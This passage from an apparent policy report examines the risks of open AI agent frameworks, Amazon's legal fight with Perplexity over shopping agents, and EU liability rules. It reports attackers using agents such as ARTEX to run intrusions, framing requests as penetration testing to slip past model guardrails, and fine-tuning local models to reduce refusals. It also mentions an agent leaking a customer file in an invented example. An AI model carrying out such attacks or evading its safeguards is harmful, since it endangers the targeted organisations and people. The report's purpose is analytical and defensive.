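Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed a method for assessing it in open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps: specifying the threat, assessing the risk that exists without the release, assessing the defences that exist without it, presenting evidence of the added risk, judging how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and stating the assumptions and uncertainties.

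Published weights give most criminals something they couldn't make themselves, because training a strong model costs far more than they could afford. A basic harness is much easier to write. Browser Harness had about 600 lines, and a coding agent could produce something similar, so a capable group gains little from the release of a general-purpose framework. A framework built for attacks gives its users more, because it also contains expertise, such as which tool to run first and what to try if that fails.

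A framework also does little until someone connects it to a model. If a stronger model comes out, the same code becomes more dangerous, so an assessment made when the framework was released can go out of date even if nobody edits the code.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 groups attack companies with an open framework in one month. Without it, 60 would have used ordinary scripts, 15 a proprietary agent and 15 a harness they built themselves. The other ten would not have attacked, so the framework's release added ten attackers, plus whatever extra speed it gave the other 90. The real numbers are unknown. Even for models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare them with existing tools.

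### Attacks on networks

ARTEX is a framework for penetration testing, in which a security team looks for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the framework's developer published it in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents carries out the steps. ARTEX has no model of its own and can connect to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and others.

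The FBI links ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Another attack, on a cloud backup service, opened a way into more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

Official bodies seem to disagree about how much ARTEX adds. The FBI says it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), says such tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". Both can be right, since beginners may gain abilities that the typical attacker already had. America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, is close to the British view. Its *Defending Against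 Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says attackers use the same techniques against the same vulnerabilities, but faster and against more organisations.

Experienced groups use ARTEX too. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six, including Salt Typhoon, that use it to speed up work they were already doing. Some could manage without it. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that one group linked to China was building its own framework and that others had experimented with private harnesses.

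| Case | Harness | Model |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX attacks | Open | Mostly DeepSeek, sometimes closed models |
| Hermes Agent attacks | Open | DeepSeek, through the company's own service |
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Closed (Claude Code) | Closed (Claude) |
| exploit_agent | Apparently private | Several, some of them run locally |
| Xanthorox, a criminal service | Open tools | Closed, including Gemini |

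The Hermes Agent case is the clearest example here of an attacker using a general-purpose open agent. Unit 42 found that the attacker gave the agent a task over Telegram, and the agent then looked for vulnerable systems, downloaded published attack code and tried it. Every automated attempt failed because the targets required a login or lacked a setting that the attack needed. The attacker had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 systems. The agent also exposed its operator by starting a file server in the wrong folder, which let the researchers read the attack tools, target lists and keys.

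Closed products have the same weaknesses. Control Risks' *The agentic shift* notes that in the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude invented facts and made poor decisions, which helped limit the damage. The most advanced case in the table, exploit_agent, doesn't seem to have depended on an open attack framework. It compared popular web software before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and attacked systems that hadn't installed it. Google's analysts said the process had no human in the loop.

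That is still unusual. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) summarises a December 5 notice in which the FBI said that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

### Fraud, spam and fake accounts

Spammers have used simple scripts to send bulk messages and fill in sign-up forms for decades. Filling in a form 100,000 times with an agent would cost $10,000 in tokens at 10 cents a task, the low end of the prices given earlier, while a script would cost almost nothing to run. An agent is more useful when the work varies, for example when a victim asks questions or a page has been redesigned. Agents are therefore probably better suited to a few high-value frauds than to mass spam.

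Open tooling has been used for financial crime. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that a financially motivated group it calls Storm-3358 began using ARTEX against financial organisations in October. This was a network attack, so it is weak evidence about ordinary scams.

India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, has warned of AI-assisted attacks that abuse trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). "AI-assisted" could refer to an open-source agent, a proprietary one or a chatbot that helped write the code, so the warning is poor evidence about any of them.

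ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that a phishing kit called COINBAIT shows signs of having been built with Lovable, a proprietary service that builds software from written requests. Xanthorox's sellers advertised it as their own purpose-built AI, but it combined public models such as Gemini with open-source tools, connected through MCP.

On fake accounts, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes people combining AI with websites and social media accounts. One Chinese influence operator used models from more than one company. They all used proprietary models for at least part of the work, and what they did doesn't require an open agent framework.

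### Where someone can still stop it

Suppose someone sells fake restaurant reviews and wants an agent to run 500 accounts on a review site. Up to four organisations could notice.

The model's provider may see hundreds of similar requests from one customer and can refuse them or close the account. In the Hermes Agent case, OpenAI's safeguards blocked some requests, and before Unit 42 shared its findings, the company had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. But providers differ in how much they refuse. According to the FBI, ARTEX users favour DeepSeek's Flash models partly because they show no obvious guardrails when the user describes the work as penetration testing. Attackers can also use stolen keys or buy access from illegal resellers, so the account a provider closes may belong to a victim.

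If the seller downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, this first check disappears. No company receives the requests, so none can refuse them or notice that they look alike. The model may still refuse because of its training, but the seller can make refusals less likely by training it further. The same would be true of a private harness connected to the same local model.

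Running a capable model locally requires expensive chips. The Hermes Agent attacker, like many ordinary users, called DeepSeek's own service instead. Anyone who rents a server gives the hosting company a chance to spot the activity. SecurityBrief describes an intruder who broke into a victim's cloud account, switched on its AI services and asked for more graphics hardware. Such a request should stand out to the victim or the cloud company. Google says it disabled accounts in several of the campaigns it found. The review seller might also want hosted browsers that are good at passing bot checks, but these usually require a paid account, which the host can close.

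The seller then has to collect money. A bank or card company can delay a payment to a new recipient or freeze an account after complaints, whatever software the customer used. This is harder when the attacker works through a company's normal payment process, as in the Indian cases, because the payment may look routine.

The review site's operator can see all 500 accounts even if the model and the server are private. Agents' behavior can also be conspicuous. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) mentions sign-in attempts exactly one second apart, and Google's analysts say the attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". Blocking the agents' internet addresses achieves little, because some ARTEX agents replaced a blocked address within minutes. CISA recommends watching for sudden bursts of activity, along with older precautions such as installing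 updates promptly, using strong login checks and giving accounts few permissions. A login requirement alone stopped some of the Hermes Agent attacks.

### The same tools in defence

Security teams use ARTEX and similar tools to test their own systems, as TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) points out. A small hospital that can't afford regular penetration tests could benefit a great deal from a free framework, for the same reason an inexperienced attacker does. General-purpose agents also help defenders. For example, OpenClaw helped Koi search for malicious skills.

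Published attack tools are also easier to study. The security firm ReversingLabs examined 184 ARTEX installations from 11 versions of the code to find behaviour that defenders could look for. By contrast, researchers learned about exploit_agent only because its operator had left a server exposed.

Governments are building defensive agents too. Britain's NCSC announced plans in July for a national system called Cyber Shield, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. As Futurescot describes it, "red" agents would look for weaknesses while "blue" agents detected and contained attacks. The British government has also tested AI models for finding flaws in its public code and plans to extend the trial to closed code. These projects are evidence that agents can help defenders, though not necessarily that open frameworks do.

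Defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* says that ranking and reviewing the findings and writing fixes must not overwhelm the people responsible. A hospital also has to make sure that a repair won't stop its equipment from working, whereas an attacker needs only one flaw that works and can ignore the systems that crash along the way. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers can therefore use AI more freely, at least for now.

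Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software companies were issuing fixes at record rates and that attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some of the fixes must have prevented attacks, but nobody can count those attacks, so comparing published incidents will always understate the benefit to defenders.

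### Agents in general, or open release?

Reports of AI-assisted attacks have increased sharply. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online tracker, lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. AI carried out part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 ones. The tracker counts published reports, so growing interest in the subject explains some of the increase.

Even a real increase in misuse wouldn't show that open release caused it. Models improved considerably over the same period, and the GTG-1002 attackers were using a closed product before ARTEX existed. The best evidence against open release comes from the NCSC, which says attacks have become cheaper largely because the frameworks are widely available and work with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The FBI's observation that beginners can use ARTEX is further evidence against it. Neither body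 has published a comparison with what those attackers would have done without these tools.

ARTEX's developer, who denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, removed the code from GitHub on October 8. Researchers then saw between 900 and 1,300 new ARTEX control pages on the internet each week, compared with fewer than ten a week in August. Many belonged to security researchers, and some were counted twice because they had changed address. The publicity may also have attracted users. Copies of the code were still available, so the episode can't show what would have happened if the developer had never published it.

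Attackers who lost ARTEX could also switch to PentAGI, HexStrike AI or Cairn, so withdrawing any one of these frameworks would make little difference. That is a poor reason to publish all of them, because together they may well give beginners something they couldn't have built. The argument against publishing is weaker for OpenClaw and Browser Use, which contain much less expertise in breaking into networks and have many more ordinary uses.

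## May an agent use a website whose owner objects?

A company whose agent shops on Amazon through the customer's own browser probably isn't breaking American anti-hacking law, even if Amazon has told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took this view in August 2026 in a preliminary, narrow ruling about Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon can still block such agents and claim that they violate its terms. The law is much less clear for a company that runs the browser on its own servers.

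### How a site tells people from software

A website's owner has to infer from incoming requests whether a person or a program is sending them. Each request comes from an internet address, which may belong to a home connection or a data centre. It usually carries a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser, such as Chrome on Windows. Scripts on the page can report screen size or pointer movements, and the site can count how many pages an account opens in a minute.

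These clues are often misleading. Hundreds of people in one office may share an IP address, and someone who uses a screen reader may never move a pointer. An agent attached to its user's open Chrome window has the same IP address and cookies as the user. A site that tightens its checks will catch more agents but also turn away more customers.

Owners can also state their wishes in robots.txt, a text file that programmers devised in 1994 for crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines. It might contain these lines:

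```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /account/
```

The site's owner asks a crawler called ExampleBot to stay out of the account pages. Crawlers can ignore the request, but the big search engines mostly complied because they were few and well known, and they needed site owners' goodwill.

Robots.txt is a poor fit for an agent that acts for one person. Such an agent may open four pages to book its user a restaurant table, whereas a crawler opens thousands for its operator. Browsers don't consult robots.txt when a person types in an address, and a developer can reasonably argue that an agent in the person's browser needn't either. A site owner can use the file to put the booking page off limits, but can't use it to allow bookings that the user approved while blocking those that the agent made by mistake.

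Robots.txt also lists crawlers by name. In August 2025 Amazon used it to restrict crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Project Mariner and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. A year later Amazon wanted to keep out Muse, Meta's new personal assistant. Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Muse had no user-agent name that Amazon could put in the file.

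Few agents are easy for websites to recognise. In the AI Agent Index, the survey of public information described earlier, seven of the 30 agents published stable identifiers that a site could check, and six resembled ordinary browsers. Browser Use advertises traffic that looks human. Its customers could include both the seller of fake reviews from the previous section and a firm that only wants to compare its suppliers' prices, and a site would have trouble telling them apart.

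### How a signed request works

Any program can call itself ExampleBot, so a name alone is very weak evidence of who is visiting a website. A signature on each web request is much harder to fake. HTTP Message Signatures, a method for signing requests, became an internet standard in 2024, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT agent.

The company first generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file on its website. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature made with the private key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

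Before the agent asks a restaurant for Friday's free tables, its harness puts together a short text with the restaurant's web address, the agent company's address, the time, and an expiry time a minute later. It signs this text with the private key and attaches the result to the request, shown here in simplified form:

```
GET /tables?day=friday
Host: restaurant.example
Signature-Agent: agent.example
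Signed parts: host, signature-agent
Created: 19:00:00   Expires: 19:01:00   Key: k7
Signature: mV4x...
```

The restaurant's server fetches key k7 from agent.example, or uses a copy it saved earlier. It rebuilds the short text from the request and uses the key to check it against the signature. The check fails if someone signed with a different key or changed any of the signed details. The expiry time makes it harder for someone to copy a valid request and send it again later. If the request passes, the restaurant still has to decide whether it wants agents from this company.

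A valid signature proves that someone with the company's private key signed those details. The restaurant therefore knows whom to complain to, and an impostor can't damage the company's reputation by using its name. The signature does not prove that a diner asked for a table or that the agent understood the request. If a malicious web page has hijacked the agent, the harness will still sign the agent's requests. A request without a signature may come from a person or from software.

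Signing is awkward for open-source tools. A project can't put its private key in public code, because anyone who downloaded the code could then sign as the project. Each user would need a separate key pair and somewhere to publish the public key, and the restaurant would receive a valid signature from someone it had never heard of. A personal key would also let different sites recognise the same user. A hosting company can avoid both problems by signing for all its customers with one key, but then the restaurant can't tell a careless customer from a careful one.

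### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and it repeated this after the launch, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). The main dispute was about the user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to send one that showed when a customer had switched on Comet's agent, the Assistant. Such a string would have let Amazon block the agent. Amazon still identified and blocked the Assistant at first, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the string.

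In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and identify its agents, as Amazon's Conditions of Use require. Four days later, Amazon sued in federal court in northern California under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Amazon alleged that Comet's agent "covertly poses as a human customer", as quoted by the technical blog Educated Guesswork. The suit was Amazon's first legal action against an AI company over autonomous shopping agents, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

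Perplexity called the threats bullying and an attack on user choice, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Its choice of identifying string was less unusual than Amazon's wording suggests. Masnick notes in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) that browsers, privacy tools and testing software leave out identifying strings every day. Comet also shares Chrome's engine. But the shop can't tell from an ordinary browser string that software, rather than a person, is choosing what to click.

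On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the disputed conduct until the court decides the case. She had earlier indicated that it was a close call. In her view, Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that a central question was whether the customer's consent was enough or the site's terms decided the matter. Chesney sided with Amazon on this question, and she also accepted that the company had spent well over $5,000, the minimum loss for a claim under the CFAA, partly on staff who built tools to block Comet.

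The order never took effect. Chesney gave Perplexity a week to appeal, and the Ninth Circuit paused the order on the day it was due to begin, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026) supported Perplexity on behalf of several groups, including the browser maker Mozilla. A second brief, described in Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, warned that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers from collecting information with automated tools. Trade groups for retailers, airlines and news publishers also filed briefs.

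### Who "accesses" a site

The appeals court vacated the injunction on August 4. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the three judges first had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers.

The Comet browser runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon. Its Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system, and the judges reasoned that only the customer's browser had done that here. They found that the Assistant couldn't be the "whoever" in the statute because it is a tool and not a person. They concluded that the customer accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity doesn't access Amazon merely by receiving screenshots and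 sending instructions.

Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a shopper's address. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to do next, whereas the Assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers. This is the best argument against the ruling. A test based on which machine sends the request is easy to apply, but it gives little weight to the role of the company whose model chooses each click. The judges left some room for the objection by declining to decide whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to access the site itself.

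Earlier cases didn't settle the question. In 2016 the same court held a company called Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, but the court assumed that this counted as access without discussing why. In a 2022 case against BrandTotal, a browser extension only recorded data that Facebook sent to users anyway, whereas the Assistant does more than that.

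Perplexity also benefited from the CFAA being a criminal law, because courts resolve real doubts about the meaning of such laws in the defendant's favour, even in civil cases. Under Amazon's reading, customers could have faced prosecution for helping Perplexity gain unauthorised access, and the judges thought Congress probably had not intended this. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason as the federal one. The Californian law may define access more broadly, but it also depends on which person caused the access.

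Amazon had little evidence of harm. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges found this harm too abstract. Only one of the security risks its expert raised involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

The decision pleased critics of the first ruling. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) called Chesney's order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. Cooley was more cautious, writing in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that the decision potentially gives developers "a measure of protection".

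Amazon asked the court to reconsider, as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reported in August. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. If the accusation is right and concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, it could matter a great deal, because the judges limited their decision to the facts before them.

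### A library at home and a browser in the cloud

Someone who runs Browser Use with Chrome on their own computer is in much the same position as a Comet customer. Their browser contacts the shop, so under the ruling they are probably the one accessing it. If they also use a local model, the library's developers have an even better defence than Perplexity, because no company receives screenshots or sends instructions.

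The user might still violate the CFAA, because the judges decided only who accesses Amazon, not whether that person is authorised to do so with an agent. An ordinary customer has Amazon's permission to open their own account, and the Ninth Circuit has previously held that breaking a website's terms isn't enough on its own to violate the CFAA. A customer who carries on after Amazon has closed the account would have a much weaker case.

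If a company hosts the library and the browser, its servers contact the shop. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray in *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court's reasoning rested partly on the opposite arrangement, in which the customer's browser sent the requests and Perplexity's servers didn't communicate directly with Amazon's. A hosting company can't make that argument, but it can say that it only rents out a computer, as any cloud provider does, and that the customer decides where the browser goes. That argument is more convincing if customers write their own programs than if the company also supplies the agent and the model that chooses each step.

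| Setup | Machine that contacts the site | Who probably accesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Library, browser and model on the user's computer | The user's | The user |
| Library and browser on the user's computer, hosted model | The user's | The user, as with Comet |
| Customer's program in a rented cloud browser | The host's | Unclear, with a fair argument for the customer |
| Company's own agent in its cloud browser | The host's | Unclear, and riskiest for the company |

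Browser Use can control a browser on the user's own computer or one in the company's cloud. Switching between them may change who is legally accessing the website, even if the agent does the same things there. Proprietary agents with cloud browsers, such as OpenAI's dots, raise the same question.

All of this applies only within the Ninth Circuit. Courts elsewhere in the United States don't have to follow its decisions, and other countries' computer-misuse laws are worded differently.

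### Terms of service and other claims

The appeals court said that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that other companies will increasingly do the same. On September 20, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had blocked Muse after asking Meta to remove the store from the assistant. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

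Amazon's customers are bound by its conditions because they accepted them, so Amazon can warn them or suspend their accounts. It has little reason to sue a customer for using an agent to make a small purchase, because the case would cost far more than it could recover and would attract publicity.

The agent's developer may have no agreement with Amazon. Amazon could still try to show that the developer knew about customers' contracts with Amazon and caused customers to break them. That would probably be easier against a product that advertises shopping on Amazon than against a general library that can open any website. A site could also claim trespass, but California law requires some harm to the computer or its operation, and one shopper's agent is unlikely to cause much. Copying a site's text or photographs might also raise copyright questions.

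A developer can win on one of these grounds and lose on another. The data company hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ, finding serious doubts about whether the CFAA applied. Later that year a district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. An agent developer in a dispute with Amazon could likewise succeed on the CFAA question and still be found in breach of Amazon's terms.

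### Users, site owners and small developers

An agent can compare prices without getting tired or distracted. Techdirt observes that Amazon designs its shop to sell people more than they came for, and that this does not work on an agent that buys only the toilet paper it was sent for. People whose disability makes a cluttered page hard to use could benefit even more. If every site could refuse every agent, these users would lose help they had chosen.

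Amazon says that agents should work openly and let businesses decide whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. The comparison is only partly convincing. A delivery app takes orders from the public and can affect a restaurant's whole business, while an agent in one customer's browser is closer to a friend sent out with a shopping list. But a shop may refuse to serve that friend, and a million agents running the same software could affect the shop as much as a delivery app affects a restaurant.

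Amazon also has commercial reasons for wanting control. It has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and by late 2025 was testing "Buy For Me", which buys goods from other companies' websites. Its concerns may still be valid. Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is more accurate.

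Smaller sites have stronger reasons to object than Amazon does. A restaurant with 12 tables could lose an evening's income if agents book tables at several restaurants and cancel late. A recipe site that depends on advertising earns nothing when software reads the page. When an OpenClaw agent altered a gym's waiting list, the gym had to deal with a member who had meant no harm. These owners may not have a security team to spot agents or lawyers to send letters about them.

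If a site blocks every agent that identifies itself, a small developer whose agent does so can lose customers to one whose agent doesn't. Signed requests would help only if sites gave access to the agents that send them.

The simplest way for a site to allow some agents and not others is to keep a list of approved ones, and such lists favour large firms. Suppose a developer needs approval from 200 sites, and each application takes three hours. The 600 hours come to two hours per customer for a firm with 300 customers, but only about two seconds per customer for a firm with a million. Large firms can also offer a site something in return, such as a share of sales. Someone who runs an open-source library at home can't realistically apply to 200 sites, and many site owners wouldn't read an application from one person.

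Sites could instead accept any valid signature, give newcomers a low limit on requests, and raise it if they behave well. Email has worked somewhat like this for years. Senders publish keys and sign their messages, and the big mail providers judge senders partly on their record. This system has made forgery harder, but people who run their own small mail servers still complain that their properly signed messages end up in spam folders.

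## Who is legally responsible when an agent built on open tools causes harm?

In the European Union and the United States, the firm that uses an agent is usually liable for any harm the agent causes. Volunteers who publish open code are exempt from most of the EU's product rules, and their licences disclaim liability. The firm therefore pays first and often can't recover the money from anyone else. This changes when a company earns money from the open code, for example by selling hosting.

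Courts don't seem to have decided a case about an agent assembled from open-source parts, so the example below is invented.

### A wrong order and a leaked file

Suppose a Dublin caterer with three staff builds an agent to order supplies. The agent runs on a rented server and uses an MIT-licensed browser library that volunteers maintain, a commercial model that the caterer pays for by the token, and a skill that someone published in an online library under a username.

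The caterer needs 480 printed wine glasses for a wedding. The wholesaler sells them in cases of 24 at €90 a case, so the order should be 20 cases for €1,800. But the skill's instructions are to enter the number of glasses in the quantity box, so the agent orders 480 cases for €43,200. The wholesaler prints the couple's names on all 11,520 glasses and won't take them back. The agent then posts a question about delivery on the wholesaler's public help page and attaches the caterer's customer file, which contains the names, addresses and food allergies of 900 people.

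| Party | Part in the harm | Likely position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Caterer | Gave the agent a card and the customer file, and required no approval | Owes the wholesaler and answers to its customers |
| Library's volunteers | Their code clicked where the model told it to | Outside the main product rules |
| Skill's author | Wrote the wrong instruction about quantities | Possibly careless, and hard to find |
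| Model company | Its model didn't question an order 24 times too large | Has duties for its model, but its contract limits what it owes |
| Server host | Ran the machine | Little to answer for unless its own security failed |

The order came from the caterer's own account, so the wholesaler can probably enforce it. The caterer's main defence is that the wholesaler must have noticed the mistake. That defence is more convincing if the caterer's earlier orders were all for about 20 cases.

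The caterer is also responsible for the leak, because it decided what the customer file was for and gave the agent access to it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the caterer normally has to report such a leak to the data protection authority within 72 hours. Customers can also claim compensation. Allergies count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

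Three newer EU laws could give the other parties duties too, but they apply from different dates and treat open-source software differently.

| Rules | Apply from | Non-commercial open-source software |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, transparency | 2 August 2026 | No general exemption for open systems |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | Suppliers of open components exempt from some duties |
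| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | The same |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting of attacks | 11 September 2026 | Exempt |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | 11 December 2027 | Exempt, with light duties for some foundations |
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Exempt |

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission, they fall under the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude. Most duties fall on "providers" and "deployers", whose definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

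The caterer is a deployer. It may also be a provider, because it assembled the agent itself, and supplying a system for one's own use counts as putting it into service.

Neither role brings many duties here, because ordering glasses isn't a high-risk use. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The caterer has to take some steps to help its staff understand AI. It may also have to make sure people at the wholesaler know when they are dealing with software.

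The EU AI Act excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone supplies them for a high-risk or banned use or they fall under the transparency rules. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, calls this exclusion surprisingly limited, and Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the Act's open-source exemptions "are not blank cheques". The transparency rules apply to systems that talk to people or generate content, as many agents do, so an open assistant such as OpenClaw could easily lose the exclusion.

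The browser library probably doesn't need the exclusion. It is unlikely to be an AI system, because it can't infer anything without a model, and the volunteers don't supply it commercially. The exclusion doesn't help the caterer, because its finished agent relies on a closed model and the caterer hasn't released the agent under an open licence.

The caterer's duties would grow considerably if it also used the agent to rank applicants for jobs as waiters, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, such as managing risks, keeping logs and arranging human oversight.

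The caterer would then need a written agreement with the model company covering the information and technical help required to comply. It wouldn't need one with the volunteers, because Article 25 exempts people who publish tools and components under an open licence. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, even open-weight ones. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages the volunteers to document their work, so the caterer might have to test the library to find out how it behaves.

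An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 kept this exemption but postponed the high-risk rules. The date for uses such as recruitment moved from August 2026 to December 2027 (official text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

The amendment also introduced fines for companies that break the rules on cooperation and written agreements in Article 25. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for a small firm. However, a company that supplied the original system can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying, perhaps in a single sentence of its documentation, that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one.

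Regulators enforce the AI Act through orders and fines, but the Act gives the caterer no claim to compensation for the glasses. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

### Security duties for sellers and foundations

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements only for software and connected devices supplied in the course of a commercial activity. It doesn't cover open-source software that its makers don't monetise, regardless of how often they release new versions or who funded the work. It also imposes no duties on people who contribute to others' projects or on websites that merely host the code.

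The volunteers, the skill's author and the online skill library are therefore probably outside the Act. So is the caterer, as long as it doesn't supply the agent to anyone else.

If the caterer sold the agent to ten other caterers, it would be responsible for the security of the whole product, including the volunteers' code. It would need to check the open components, for example by looking at their update history, searching public lists of vulnerabilities or running its own tests. It would have to fix any flaw it found and tell the maintainers. A caterer that had built on Browser Use in mid-2025 could have found the fault in the domain list with a simple search.

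The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open software intended for commercial use and play a main part in keeping it going. The OpenClaw Foundation probably qualifies, since Microsoft and others build products on its code. According to Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, a steward must have a documented security policy and encourage developers to handle and report vulnerabilities. Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking the Act.

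Some of the Act's provisions have applied since September 2026, as BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* notes, and the rest will apply from December 2027. Manufacturers already have to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

### When a defective agent injures someone

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it explicitly covers software. According to the preamble reproduced by Lexaris, this includes hosted software but not source code on its own.

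The Directive covers products first supplied after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which left products first supplied that day under neither directive until the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May. Products first supplied earlier stay under the old rules, even if they cause harm years later. Courts may have to decide when a company first supplied a hosted agent that it changes every week.

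Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* explains that contributing to such software, or posting it in an open repository without a commercial purpose, doesn't count as putting it on the market. The library's volunteers are therefore unlikely to be liable under the Directive. The same applies to the skill's author if the skill has an open licence and isn't part of a business.

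Even if every part of the agent came from a company, the Directive would help anyone in the glasses case very little. Only people, not firms, can claim under it, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. The caterer's €43,200 doesn't fit any of these categories. The customers would normally have to rely on the GDPR, because the agent exposed their data but didn't destroy or corrupt it.

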